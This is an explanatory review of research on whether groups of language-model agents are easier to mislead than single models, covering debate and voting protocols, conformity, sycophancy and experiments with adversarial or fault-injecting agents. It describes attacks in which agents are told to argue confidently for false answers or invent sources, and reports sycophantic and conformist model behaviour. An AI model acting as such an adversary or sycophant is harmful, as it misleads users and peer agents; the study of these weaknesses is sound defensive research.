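# Whether groups of language-model agents are easier to mislead than a single model

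## What it means for a group to be more fragile than one model

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, for instance by answering a question in it. A multi-agent system combines several calls to such a model, or several different models, so that at least one reads another's output before the system gives its final answer. Each participant is called an agent. Agents may divide a job, with one searching the web and another writing up the findings, or they may all discuss the same question. Developers often present systems that use discussion as more reliable than a single model, on the intuition that an agent that avoided a mistake can point it out to one that made it. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe this expectation as the premise of systems whose agents debate and check one another, and they test it by having some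 agents in the discussion argue for a falsehood.

A model in a group reads its peers' messages as part of its prompt, so a false message can lead it to answer wrongly when it would have been right alone. Peer messages can also correct a model's mistakes. Which effect is larger is mostly an empirical question, but the answer depends to a surprising degree on what the group is compared with.

### From several answers to one

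In a debate, agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and may revise their own over several rounds. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, ran a typical version with three agents, each playing a different expert, for at most five turns. They compared two families of rules for combining the three opinions into one answer.

Under voting, the agents propose several solutions and then choose among them. Kaesberg and colleagues let their agents talk for three turns before the vote and held another round if there was a tie. In simple voting, each agent has one vote. The agents can also rank the solutions, divide 25 points among them, or approve as many as they like. Approval voting produced no decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

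Under consensus, agents are prompted to converge on one solution, and the debate stops once more than half, more than two thirds, or all of them agree, depending on the threshold. Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average, compared with 3.38 for voting. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), the consensus answer is instead whatever the last speaker holds at the final turn, which gives that speaker considerable power. In other systems, a separate model acts as a judge, reading the debate and deciding the answer. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, call these systems centralized and those without a judge decentralized.

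In independent voting, several samples answer without seeing each other, and the most common answer wins. Because a model usually chooses its words with some randomness, one model can supply all the samples, and the method is then called self-consistency. Independent voting is not a multi-agent system by the definition above, since no sample reads another. The literature sometimes uses "voting" both for this method and for voting after discussion. *L-MAD* (2026), a comparison of debate structures in legal reasoning, uses the word for a protocol that keeps the lines of reasoning separate until the final count, whereas in the work of Kaesberg and colleagues, agents vote after three turns of reading one another. The difference matters here because a peer cannot mislead an independent voter.

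The choice between consensus and voting affects accuracy even when nobody plants a falsehood. Working mainly with a small model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), Kaesberg and colleagues found that consensus scored 2.8 points higher on tests of knowledge, while voting scored about 13 points higher on tests of reasoning. The reasoning figure averages very different gaps, including 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 0.2 on a set of multi-step questions. In *L-MAD*, consensus generally did better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, and voting did better with models of about 8 billion, which tended to settle too early on whichever line of reasoning came first or dominated.

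### How a false claim gets in

Misinformation here means false content relevant to the question, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. An agent may pick it up from a web page or a document that a search tool retrieves. It may also invent a fact or misread a sound source, then pass the error to the others in an ordinary message. An attacker may also control one of the agents.

Becker and colleagues study honest agents with bad information. They give a false passage to some agents in a group of three, and all three follow the same debate protocol. A misinformed agent is not told to persuade anybody and may disregard the passage. It stated the intended wrong answer in its first turn in only 30 to 64% of debates, depending on the model and the task. When a single model read a relevant false passage, its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 points, while irrelevant or empty passages changed it by at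 most 6 points in all but one case.

An adversarial agent argues for a false answer on purpose. Huang and colleagues put none, one or three of these agents into groups of ten, which discussed a single factual question for 16 rounds. The attackers could only post messages, but they argued for the same false answer whenever the topic came up. One misinformed agent and one attacker both count as "one bad agent in the group", but they expose the group to very different amounts of false information, so applying results from one setting to the other requires justification.

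Exposure is the number or share of agents that have read the false claim from its original source. An agent that hears the claim only from a peer does not count as exposed. This distinction lets us ask how much of the damage comes from the source and how much from the conversation between agents. Huang and colleagues use the word differently, for any turn that comes after an attacker's message.

### Why a model may give way to its peers

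Conformity is changing an answer because peers hold another one. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments of the 1950s, people judging the length of lines often followed a majority that was plainly wrong. Social psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along to fit in. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues looked for the normative kind with a question that has no right answer, such as whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt assigned the model a preference and reported that others in the meeting wanted the opposite. Four of six models switched more often when the ballot carried names than when it was anonymous, and a fifth model did so once the prompt added that the vote would affect a later evaluation. The names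 gave the models no evidence about which fruit to display, so informational conformity cannot explain the difference. "Normative" here describes a pattern in the output and does not establish that a model wants acceptance.

Sycophancy is the corresponding tendency towards users. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define it as affirming a user's stance even when it conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgment. They trace its growth to a common stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers with a high reward. If people prefer answers that agree with them, those answers will tend to get a higher reward. People do seem to prefer them, since participants in the studies reported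 in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality.

Shapira and colleagues quantify how reward changes behaviour. Let A be 1 when an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, r be the reward, and β be the strength of the training pressure. For small β, training changes the rate of endorsement by approximately β × Cov(A, r), where the covariance is taken over the answers the model would have given before this training. Sycophancy therefore grows if agreeing answers already tended to earn more reward than correcting ones. If the model almost always corrected the user before training, there is very little sycophancy for training to amplify.

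This explanation is less secure when extended from users to peers. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that training models to cooperate may teach them to defer to whatever is in the prompt, including the reported views of a group. But pleasing the user is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a panel of named peers moved a model to the wrong answer on 75.75% of questions, while a user's own assertion did so on only 44.0%. Without a closing statement that the peers all agreed, however, their opinions misled the model no more often than the user's assertion did.

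The tendency doesn't begin with RLHF either. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identified the components of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, through which a stated opinion influences the answer. Seven of the ten most influential components were the same before and after the later stages of training, which roughly doubled the effect of the strongest one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a count of changed answers reflects both how strongly a claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its original answer, and that later training mostly changes the firmness. The cautious reading is that training a model to please people strengthens a susceptibility it had already acquired by learning from text.

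A model that reads its peers' responses may change its answer for better or worse. A harmful flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one, and a corrective flip is a change from a wrong answer to a right one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls these changes regressive and progressive sycophancy when a user's pressure causes them. A model that ignored its peers would make neither kind of flip, so there would be no point in having it read their responses.

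### More fragile than which single model?

Suppose that one agent in a group reads a false passage and the group answers a set of questions. Calling the group "more fragile than a single model" means that its accuracy is lower than some baseline. The baseline could be a single model that has read nothing false, a single model that has read the passage, or a set of separate samples from the model. In the last case, called an exposure-matched baseline, there are as many samples as the group has agents, the same number have read the passage, and the samples don't communicate. Whether the group counts as more fragile can depend on which baseline is used, even when everyone agrees on the measurements.

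Suppose, for example, that a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one 80% of the time if it has read nothing false and 40% of the time if it has read a false passage. Three agents, one of which has read the passage, answer independently, and the majority wins. The majority is right if both unexposed agents are right (probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if exactly one of them is right and the exposed agent is also right (probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.128). The group is therefore right 76.8% of the time.

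The vote is far more accurate than one exposed model, which is right 40% of the time, but less accurate than one unexposed model, which is right 80% of the time. Neither comparison is quite fair, because they assume we know whether the single model has seen the falsehood, while each agent in the group has a one-in-three chance of seeing it. A single model with the same chance is right 66.7% of the time (two thirds of 80% plus one third of 40%), and the vote is more accurate than that too. The table extends the example to other levels of exposure.

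| Agents exposed, of three | Majority vote is right | One model with the same chance of exposure is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 54.4% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 40.0% |

In the last row, the group does worse than one exposed model because of majority voting alone, since the agents never communicate. With two possible answers, a majority of independent voters is more likely than a single voter to pick the answer each voter tends to give. Voting therefore helps while each voter is right more than half the time and hurts once the passage has pushed them below that. The comparison also changes if we measure the drop in accuracy instead of accuracy itself. The passage lowers a single model's accuracy by 40 points, but it lowers the vote's accuracy by 12.8 points when one agent reads it and 54.4 when all three do. All these figures assume that the agents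 err independently, which may well not be true of copies of one model.

Suppose the three agents talk before they vote, still with one exposed, and score 72%. A developer could truthfully advertise the debate as resistant to misinformation, because it scores higher than both the exposed model and the model with equal risk. But the same three agents score 4.8 points higher when they vote without talking, so a critic could also truthfully say that talking made them easier to mislead.

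Published experiments differ in what they compare. Yao and colleagues compare debates with the best single model among the participants and do not plant a false passage. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, compare a model's answers when it is alone with its answers after a message that several peers agree on another answer. This isolates the influence of peers on one agent but does not show what a whole group would finally decide. Huang and colleagues compare ten agents, one of them an attacker, with a lone agent facing the same attacker, and Becker and colleagues use exposure-matched samples. Debates also use more computation than a single answer, so a fair test may have to equalize that as well.

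One view of the evidence is that groups filter out errors, because agents with the right answer expose a false claim and correct their peers. The opposing view is that peers make a model easier to mislead, because agents give up correct answers under the influence of others and then pass the falsehood on. Both views assume that the conversation between agents matters, but it may have little effect either way if a group's accuracy depends mainly on how many agents read the false claim and how the system combines their answers.

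## The view that groups filter out errors

The oldest argument that a group can be more reliable than its members doesn't require them to talk to each other. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) state his theorem for a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

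To calculate this probability for n voters, we add up the chances of every possible correct majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. With three voters, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five voters and 92.2% with eleven.

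Two extra voters can change a majority's answer only when the existing voters are split by a single vote. If each voter is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of three is wrong by one vote in 18.9% of cases. Two added voters are both right 49% of the time, so they correct a wrong answer in 9.3% of all cases. The original three are right by one vote more often, in 44.1% of cases, but the added voters are both wrong only 9% of the time, so they overturn a right answer in 4.0% of all cases. Adding them therefore raises the majority's accuracy by 5.3 points, from 78.4% to 83.7%. If each voter is right only 30% of the time, adding voters lowers the majority's accuracy, and a majority of eleven is right in just 7.8% of cases.

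### What discussion is supposed to add

Voting does not help with questions that most of the voters get wrong. Discussion might help, because agents exchange reasons as well as answers. A wrong solution to an arithmetic problem usually contains a wrong step, which another agent can find by redoing the calculation. A wrong answer should therefore be harder to defend than a right one, and a single correct agent could persuade a mistaken majority.

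Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the form of debate that later work took up, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. An earlier proposal, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), had two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Du and colleagues mostly used copies of ChatGPT as the agents. In one example, two agents had to count the gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds. It reached 595 one round later.

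With three agents and two rounds, debate scored 81.8% on 100 arithmetic problems, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote of three agents and 67.0% for a single agent. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 85%, majority voting 81% and a single agent 77%, but the gap between debate and voting was within the margins of error. Debate also beat a single agent on multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, by 71.1% to 63.9%. Du and colleagues did not report a majority vote on those questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the discussion.

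Supporters' best evidence for discussion is a set of cases in which every agent started out wrong and the group ended up right, which voting can never achieve. One problem concerns a 200 GB download at 2 GB a minute. The download stops at 40%, waits 20 minutes for a restart, and begins again from zero. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it did not account for the second attempt having to fetch the whole file. Google's Bard answered 100 minutes, but its explanation mentioned that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download. ChatGPT used that figure in its next answer and correctly added 40, 20 and 100 minutes to get 160.

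Du and colleagues also noticed that agents quickly dropped a claim when the copies disagreed on it, but were very hard to talk out of one that all the copies made. If this holds generally, a false claim should spread mainly where the model was already unsure. However, nobody had planted a falsehood in these debates, and some still converged on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

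Later designs gave the agents different roles, built them from different models, or added a judge. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), Chen, Niu and colleagues survey this work and report that Khan and colleagues found models tend to be more persuasive when they argue for the correct answer. Other researchers found that debate often did no better than a single model given the same amount of computation. Chen, Niu and colleagues accept these results but blame the instructions the agents received. They argue that agents told to defend opposite answers will mislead the judge to win, and that agents told to reach agreement will hide disagreements the judge needed to see. Their own protocol asks debaters to supply evidence the other missed, concede correct points, and support their claims with quotations, which are checked for an exact match.

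They tested it on the task of spotting mistakes in GPT-4's responses, using a score from 0 to 100 that gives most weight to finding every mistake. Over ten runs, a collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.5, against 81.0 for the better of the two models alone. A debate aimed at consensus scored 82.1, and a competitive one only 62.1. When GPT-4o-mini had a much weaker partner, the collaborative debate scored 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini's score alone. These results support debate only between different models of similar ability that are told to collaborate or seek consensus, and even then the gain is a couple of points.

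Chen, Niu and colleagues also offer a proof that collaborative debate is at least as good as the alternatives, but they define collaborative debaters as agents that aim to inform the judge about the truth. Whether a prompt can produce such agents has to be tested, and even an agent that sincerely tries to inform the judge may pass on a falsehood if it is misinformed.

### A programming team with one altered fact

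Direct support for filtering comes from teams in which one member has a fact wrong. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a team of five agents to solve short programming problems in Python. A project manager interpreted the task, three coders wrote the program together, and an executor ran it and reported the result. By a knowledge conflict they mean a disagreement between agents about a fact. (Elsewhere, the term often means a clash between what a model learned in training and what its prompt says.)

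For each problem, Ju and colleagues picked a fact that the standard solution relies on and altered it for one of the three coders. For example, the altered coder would use distinct(), which Python does not have, instead of set() to remove duplicates from a list. They altered the facts using three methods. ROME rewrites parameters in one layer of the model, MEND uses a second network to adjust parameters in several layers, and IKE leaves the parameters unchanged and puts the false fact in the prompt along with examples. They ran each team five times and measured how well the final programs did on the tests.

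| Alteration to one coder | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | InternLM 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.46% | 30.73% | 5.00% |
| ROME | 70.98% | 29.94% | 5.37% |
| MEND | 71.34% | 28.85% | 3.90% |
| IKE | 71.71% | 31.22% | 3.54% |

For the two more capable models, the success rate rose or fell by less than two percentage points. Success fell by a larger proportion for InternLM's teams under MEND and IKE, but they solved so few problems that it is hard to draw conclusions from the drop. Increasing discussion from one round to three raised the Llama teams' success rate from 30.73% to 42.39% without the altered fact and from 31.22% to 45.06% when a coder had the fact wrong.

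Ju and colleagues attribute the stability to self-repair, meaning that the team found another way to solve the problem. One task was to compute a number sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous four. In all five normal runs, Qwen's teams built up a list with the function append(). When one coder had learned that the function was called add(), three of the five programs did not use append(). One kept only the last four terms and wrote out a new list at each step, and another used four separate variables.

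This example is more dramatic than the overall pattern. Qwen's teams did not use the fact in question in 61.6% of their programs even before it was altered, and altering it raised that share only to between 63.1% and 64.8%. Most programs therefore never depended on the fact that Ju and colleagues changed. As they point out, there are usually several ways to write a program, so a team can often avoid relying on a particular fact. A question about the year of a treaty can't be answered without the date.

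Self-repair also had a limit. When ROME altered ten facts per problem in one coder, Llama's teams produced a program in only 62% of attempts, down from 99% with one altered fact. Yet the success rate fell only from 29.94% to 28.41%, so most of the missing programs would not have worked anyway. When ten false facts were put in the prompt instead, the teams still produced a program in 97% of attempts. The drop under ROME may therefore have more to do with damage to the model from repeated editing than with misinformation overwhelming the team.

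The executor may account for much of this result. If a coder calls distinct(), Python stops with an error message that names the missing function. The coders were instructed to fix any error the executor reported or, if they could not, to think of a different approach. Running the code could therefore expose a false fact without any peer recognizing it as false. Ju and colleagues did not test a team without an executor, nor did they test a single coder who had the same altered fact and could run the code. Their result shows that this kind of team tolerates one confused coder, but it does not show whether the other coders contributed to that tolerance.

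### Which teams can repair a mistake

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), not to be confused with the Huang, Zou and colleagues of the previous section, studied whether a team's structure affects how much one faulty agent harms its performance. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* compares six existing systems on programming, mathematics, translation, and judging the quality of texts. In a linear team, work passes one way down a chain. In a flat team, agents talk to each other as equals. In a hierarchical team, some agents talk among themselves while another ranks above them, for instance as a judge. The researchers either rewrote one agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages.

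Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer and can compare them. The three structures ranked in the same order with both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and with both methods of introducing mistakes. The exact figures are less certain, because in their conclusion the researchers report hierarchical losses of 12.1 and 9.2 points for the two methods, which do not average to 5.5. The mix of tasks may also favour the hierarchies, since the researchers tested one linear and one flat system only on programming, where a faulty agent did by far the most damage (22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation).

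In some cases, inserting an error even improved the result. One pair of agents was working on a program that already contained a bug when the researchers added a more obvious one. The second agent noticed the new bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. But teams with no faulty member scored only about 5 points higher than a single agent on average, and one faulty member could eliminate that advantage. The single agent in this comparison was not faulty, which made it a harder baseline to beat than a faulty one.

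Teams did much better when agents could challenge or correct each other's messages. In a linear team of three programming agents, one faulty agent cut the score from 76.2% to 43.3%. Huang, Zhou and colleagues then told every agent that it could challenge what it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Together, these measures raised the score to 75.0%.

McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, suspected that linear teams look fragile mainly because no agent at the end can repair the work. They ran a chain of agents that wrote short programs, with one agent introducing faults on purpose, and repeated this with models of different sizes. In the basic chain, a reviewer could report on the program, but no agent could act on the report. The other version added an agent that read the report and corrected the program.

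Without the repair step, larger models lost more accuracy when an agent introduced faults. The smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, solved 23% of the problems with or without the faults. The largest, with 27 billion, fell from 97.6% to 43.9%, because a more capable model was also better at carrying out harmful instructions. With the repair step, it scored 97.0% despite the faults. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the repair step reduced the loss from 23.8 percentage points to 2.4.

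These agents could not run the code, so they made the repairs by reading it. This is evidence that a model can catch another agent's mistakes by reading alone, at least in short programs with a single agent at fault. But the repairing agent used the same model as the others, and that model could solve nearly all the problems when undisturbed, so it could have repaired the program by writing a new one. When no agent introduced faults, the repair step did not improve the largest model's score. The chain recovered what the model could already do. The last agent also had the final say, so it did not have to persuade the others.

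### What the view has to assume

A simple calculation shows what must be true for discussion to filter errors. Suppose that two agents answer a set of questions and then debate. Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right at the start, and q the share of those on which the debate ends with the right answer. If the debate leaves the other questions as they were, then

accuracy after debate = average accuracy of the two agents alone + d × (q − ½)

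If two independent agents are each right 70% of the time, exactly one of them will be right on 42% of questions. If 80% of the debates on those questions end on the right answer, accuracy rises to 82.6%. If only half do, accuracy stays at 70%, and if 40% do, it falls to 65.8%. This calculation leaves out the cases Du and colleagues observed in which both agents start out wrong and correct each other, so it understates how much a good debate can improve accuracy.

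For d to be large, the agents must make different mistakes, as different models often do. Chen, Niu and colleagues calculated that if a pair of models always settled on the right answer when either had it, they would make between 18% and 77% fewer errors than the better one alone. Results from Ju and colleagues also suggest that mixing models helps. Llama's success rate rose from 30.7% to 46.8% when coders based on Qwen and InternLM replaced two of its three coders, although the gain may come from adding a better programmer, since Qwen's own teams scored over 70%. Copies of one model are less likely to make different mistakes. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that even voters who never influence each other can err together because they have seen the same misleading evidence.

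For q to exceed one half, truth must persuade better than falsehood. Chen, Niu and colleagues express a related condition in terms of an ideal judge. A message m should shift the judge's log-odds in favour of an answer by

log [P(m | the answer is right) / P(m | the answer is wrong)]

If an agent would argue just as convincingly for the answer whether the answer was right or wrong, this is the logarithm of one, which is zero, and the argument gives the judge no information.

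Khan and colleagues' finding suggests that models do argue better for the truth. But when Chen, Niu and colleagues ran consensus-seeking debates using the protocol of Du and colleagues, the agents settled disagreements largely without regard to which of them was right. Huang, Zhou and colleagues found something similar in programming, where claims should be easiest to check. Agents in all six systems could accept faulty code when it included a comment stating that the bug had been corrected, although they caught the same error without the comment.

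A correct answer is easiest to defend when an agent can check it by redoing the arithmetic or running the program. Agents have much less to check a factual answer against. An agent that has read a false passage can quote it, while a peer that remembers the right answer may have only its memory to offer in reply.

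## The view that peers make a model easier to mislead

On the opposing view, reading peers' messages does more harm than good. A model answering alone can go wrong because of what it learned in training or what its user gave it. A model in a group also reads claims from agents that may be mistaken or hostile, and it may read the same claim in every round.

Early evidence came from *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Three agents debated for three rounds, then took a majority vote. One agent received a wrong answer and instructions to convince the other two of it. On questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, this adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to almost 40%.

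The vote alone can produce a large part of such a drop. In the earlier two-answer example, three independent agents, each right 80% of the time, gave a right majority 89.6% of the time. If one of them always voted for the wrong answer, both of the others would have to be right, and the figure would fall to 64% even without any persuasion.

Amayuelas and colleagues also compared the agents' first vote, cast before they read each other's answers, with their last. The adversary took part in both votes, so the difference comes from the discussion. Accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points in groups of GPT-3.5 agents. In groups of GPT-4o agents, it fell by about 6 points on general knowledge and medicine but rose by 2.6 points on misconceptions and 8.8 on law. The honest agents in the GPT-4o groups also agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start. So the adversary persuaded the weaker models,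 while the strongest one mostly resisted. On the misconception questions, groups of weaker agents did not recover even over nine rounds of discussion. Warning the agents about a possible adversary helped some models but not others.

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the same range, a loss of 10 to 40%, and a rise of more than 30% in agreement on wrong answers. It also uses the same techniques to make the adversary more convincing, so this later result adds little independent support.

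### Ten agents and a repeated falsehood

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang and colleagues measure only what happens to the honest agents, excluding the attackers. All ten agents in a conversation ran on the same model. Each spoke once per round, in a random order, and could see the previous five rounds. The honest agents had a name, a trait such as "historian" or "engineer", and instructions to take part naturally in a group chat. Nobody warned them about attackers or asked them to check facts. The attackers had to state the false answer confidently, push back politely against doubt, and support anyone who came to accept it, but were not allowed to invent citations.

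The 143 questions came from three collections. CounterFact pairs facts with false alternatives, PopQA covers many obscure subjects, and SimpleQA contains short questions designed to be hard for ChatGPT. The false answer was always the same type of thing as the correct one. When the question was who wrote *The Kraken Wakes*, the attackers argued for Muriel Spark instead of John Wyndham. Huang and colleagues kept only questions that a separate screening model often answered correctly and almost never answered with the false alternative.

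After each round, the researchers asked every honest agent the question in a separate call that the other agents could not see. Another model then labelled this private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain. Averaged across six models, 0.6% of honest agents ended up with the false answer when there was no attacker, 44.8% when there was one, and 60.5% when there were three. With one attacker, the share ranged from 19% to 74% depending on the model and the question set.

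Most of the damage happened early. In five of the six models, the share of honest agents that adopted the false answer reached half its final level within one round, and about 80% of the eventual damage had occurred by the fourth. The sixth model, GPT-OSS-120B, would have seemed the most robust in a short test, because its share after the first round was the lowest of the six, at 23%. But that share kept rising and ended the highest, at 76% with three attackers.

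Knowing the answer beforehand did not reliably protect a model either. GPT-OSS-120B and Tencent's HY3-preview each answered 85% of the CounterFact questions correctly before any discussion. Against three attackers, agents running on GPT-OSS-120B ended up giving the false answer for 80% of the facts they had known, compared with 25% for HY3-preview. Six models are too few to explain this difference, but it shows that a developer can't choose a robust model by its accuracy alone.

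### Errors that stay out of the conversation

Huang and colleagues found that honest agents adopted a false answer in private more often than they endorsed it in public. In most studies of conformity under majority pressure, people or models do the opposite, going along with the group in public but keeping their own answer in private. Huang and colleagues looked at the turns honest agents took after an attacker had spoken, in conversations with three attackers. The agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of these turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. When an agent's private answer was false, the agent publicly endorsed that answer 34.3% of the time, ignored it 36.6% of the time and hedged 21.2% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, the agent rejected it.

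In one conversation, the attackers argued that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, though he was born in Amsterdam. An honest agent called Grace had already given Orchies as her private answer. But in the chat, she noted that many of the others had come across Amsterdam and asked whether there was a reason for the discrepancy, so someone reading the conversation would think she was undecided.

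This is a problem for the idea that groups filter out errors, since a peer can't correct a mistake that nobody states. Agents with the right answer also didn't reliably defend it. They rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns and mostly ignored it or hedged in the rest.

The private answer might have been a summary of the chat rather than what the agent itself would answer, because the instructions told the agent to draw on both its knowledge and the discussion. Huang and colleagues checked this by putting new questions to the same agents, using saved conversations. When they asked agents for the answer they themselves believed, the share ending on the false answer fell only from 58.8% to 53.1%. (The starting figure differs from 60.5% because they used a sample of the questions.) Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no difference, so the agents were not just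 trying to stay consistent. When asked what the group had concluded, some agents reported that it had settled on the falsehood but gave the true answer as their own. The wording mattered more for some models, such as Google's Gemma 4, where asking for the agent's own view lowered the share from 69.8% to 54.8%.

Timing could also have created the gap, since an agent might speak first and be persuaded later in the same round. But 87.7% of the false private answers were already false before the round began. Huang and colleagues also compared first speakers' public answers with their private answers from just before the round, and last speakers' public answers with their private answers from just after it. No other message came between the two answers in these cases, and the agents still hedged on or ignored the claim in 54 to 56% of the turns with a false private answer, compared with 57.8%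 for all turns.

The labels are a weaker point. A second model agreed with the labelling model on 87.5% of a sample of private answers, and correcting for the disagreements would lower the result for three attackers from 60.5% to 57.8%. Public messages are harder to label, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model may have missed implicit endorsements. The true gap between private and public answers may therefore be smaller than they report.

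The term "private belief" also calls for caution, because whenever an agent gave a private answer after the first round, its prompt still contained up to five rounds of conversation, including the attackers' messages. The model's parameters had not changed, so a fresh copy without the conversation would presumably have answered as before. The agents also had no search tool or document to check the claim against, so the experiment shows only how they respond to confident repetition when relying on memory.

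### Whether misled agents mislead the rest

For a group to amplify an error, honest agents must pass it on after they adopt it. Huang and colleagues report that, in conversations with three attackers, an honest agent that did not hold the false answer had a 9% chance of switching to it in the next round if no other honest agent had yet adopted it. The chance was 66% if five or more had. They conclude that attackers start the spread and honest agents continue it.

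But the same pattern could arise if honest agents never influenced each other. All the agents in a conversation run on the same model and discuss the same question, so if one of them is easy to mislead on it, the rest probably are too. Suppose that the model is shaky on half the questions, where the attackers have a 50% chance per round of getting each remaining honest agent to switch, and firm on the other half, where the chance is 5%. Even with no influence among honest agents, one that has not switched after the first round has a 5.5% chance of switching in the next if none of its six honest peers has switched, and a 50% chance if five or six have. The difference arises because the model is almost certainly firm on the question in the first case and shaky on it in the second.

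The rise from 9% to 66% is therefore compatible with the falsehood spreading among honest agents, but it does not measure that spread. Misled agents also endorsed the falsehood in only about a third of their turns, which limits how much they could have spread it. In a cleaner test, researchers would script some honest agents to switch to the falsehood at random, then compare how the others answer the same questions with and without a switch.

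It is similarly unclear whether publicly conceding causes an agent to switch to the false answer. Among agents that held the true answer before a round, 39.7% of those that publicly endorsed the false claim held the false answer afterwards, compared with 2.3% of those that publicly corrected it. The difference persisted among agents that spoke first in the round (27.8% and 1.8%), so later speakers can't have persuaded them to concede. But an agent that concedes may already be less sure of its answer, and Huang and colleagues accept that only a controlled intervention could settle the question.

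### More, stronger and wordier peers

In many systems, one agent makes the final decision after consulting the others. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies how such an agent responds to five peers. Each peer supplied an answer and a one-sentence reason. The adversarial peers all argued for the same wrong option and had permission to invent sources. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy on ten-option questions in science, mathematics and engineering. The peers ran on the same model as the deciding agent.

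| Adversarial peers, of five | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42.2% | 37.3% | 46.8% | 54.1% |
| 0 | 42.5% | 38.2% | 53.8% | 58.7% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 37.8% | 51.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 34.2% | 47.8% | 54.3% |
| 3 | 26.5% | 20.3% | 41.2% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 10.3% | 29.3% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 15.2% |

Accuracy usually falls most sharply once adversaries form a majority. With five adversaries, two of the models score below the 10% they would get by guessing. But with only one or two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku do at least as well as they do alone, because they gain enough from their honest peers to make up for the dishonest ones.

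Ko and colleagues probably increased the deciding agent's deference by telling it to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and not to explain its reasoning. An agent that followed five unanimous peers was therefore partly following instructions. But OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, was also misled by GPT-4o adversaries on questions designed to reveal racial stereotypes. When a question lacked the information to settle it, the right answer was "unknown", which o4-mini chose 98.6% of the time with two adversaries, 66.8% with three and 27.8% with five. When the question did contain the answer, o4-mini was still right 71.7% of the time against five adversaries, so evidence in the prompt gave it some protection.

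Deciding agents scored lower against more capable adversaries. With three adversaries, a deciding agent running on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 29.9% across all the exam subjects when the adversaries used the same model, and 22.6% when they used the 14-billion-parameter version. An agent running on the 14-billion version scored 31.3% against adversaries using the same model and 37.4% against adversaries using the 7-billion version.

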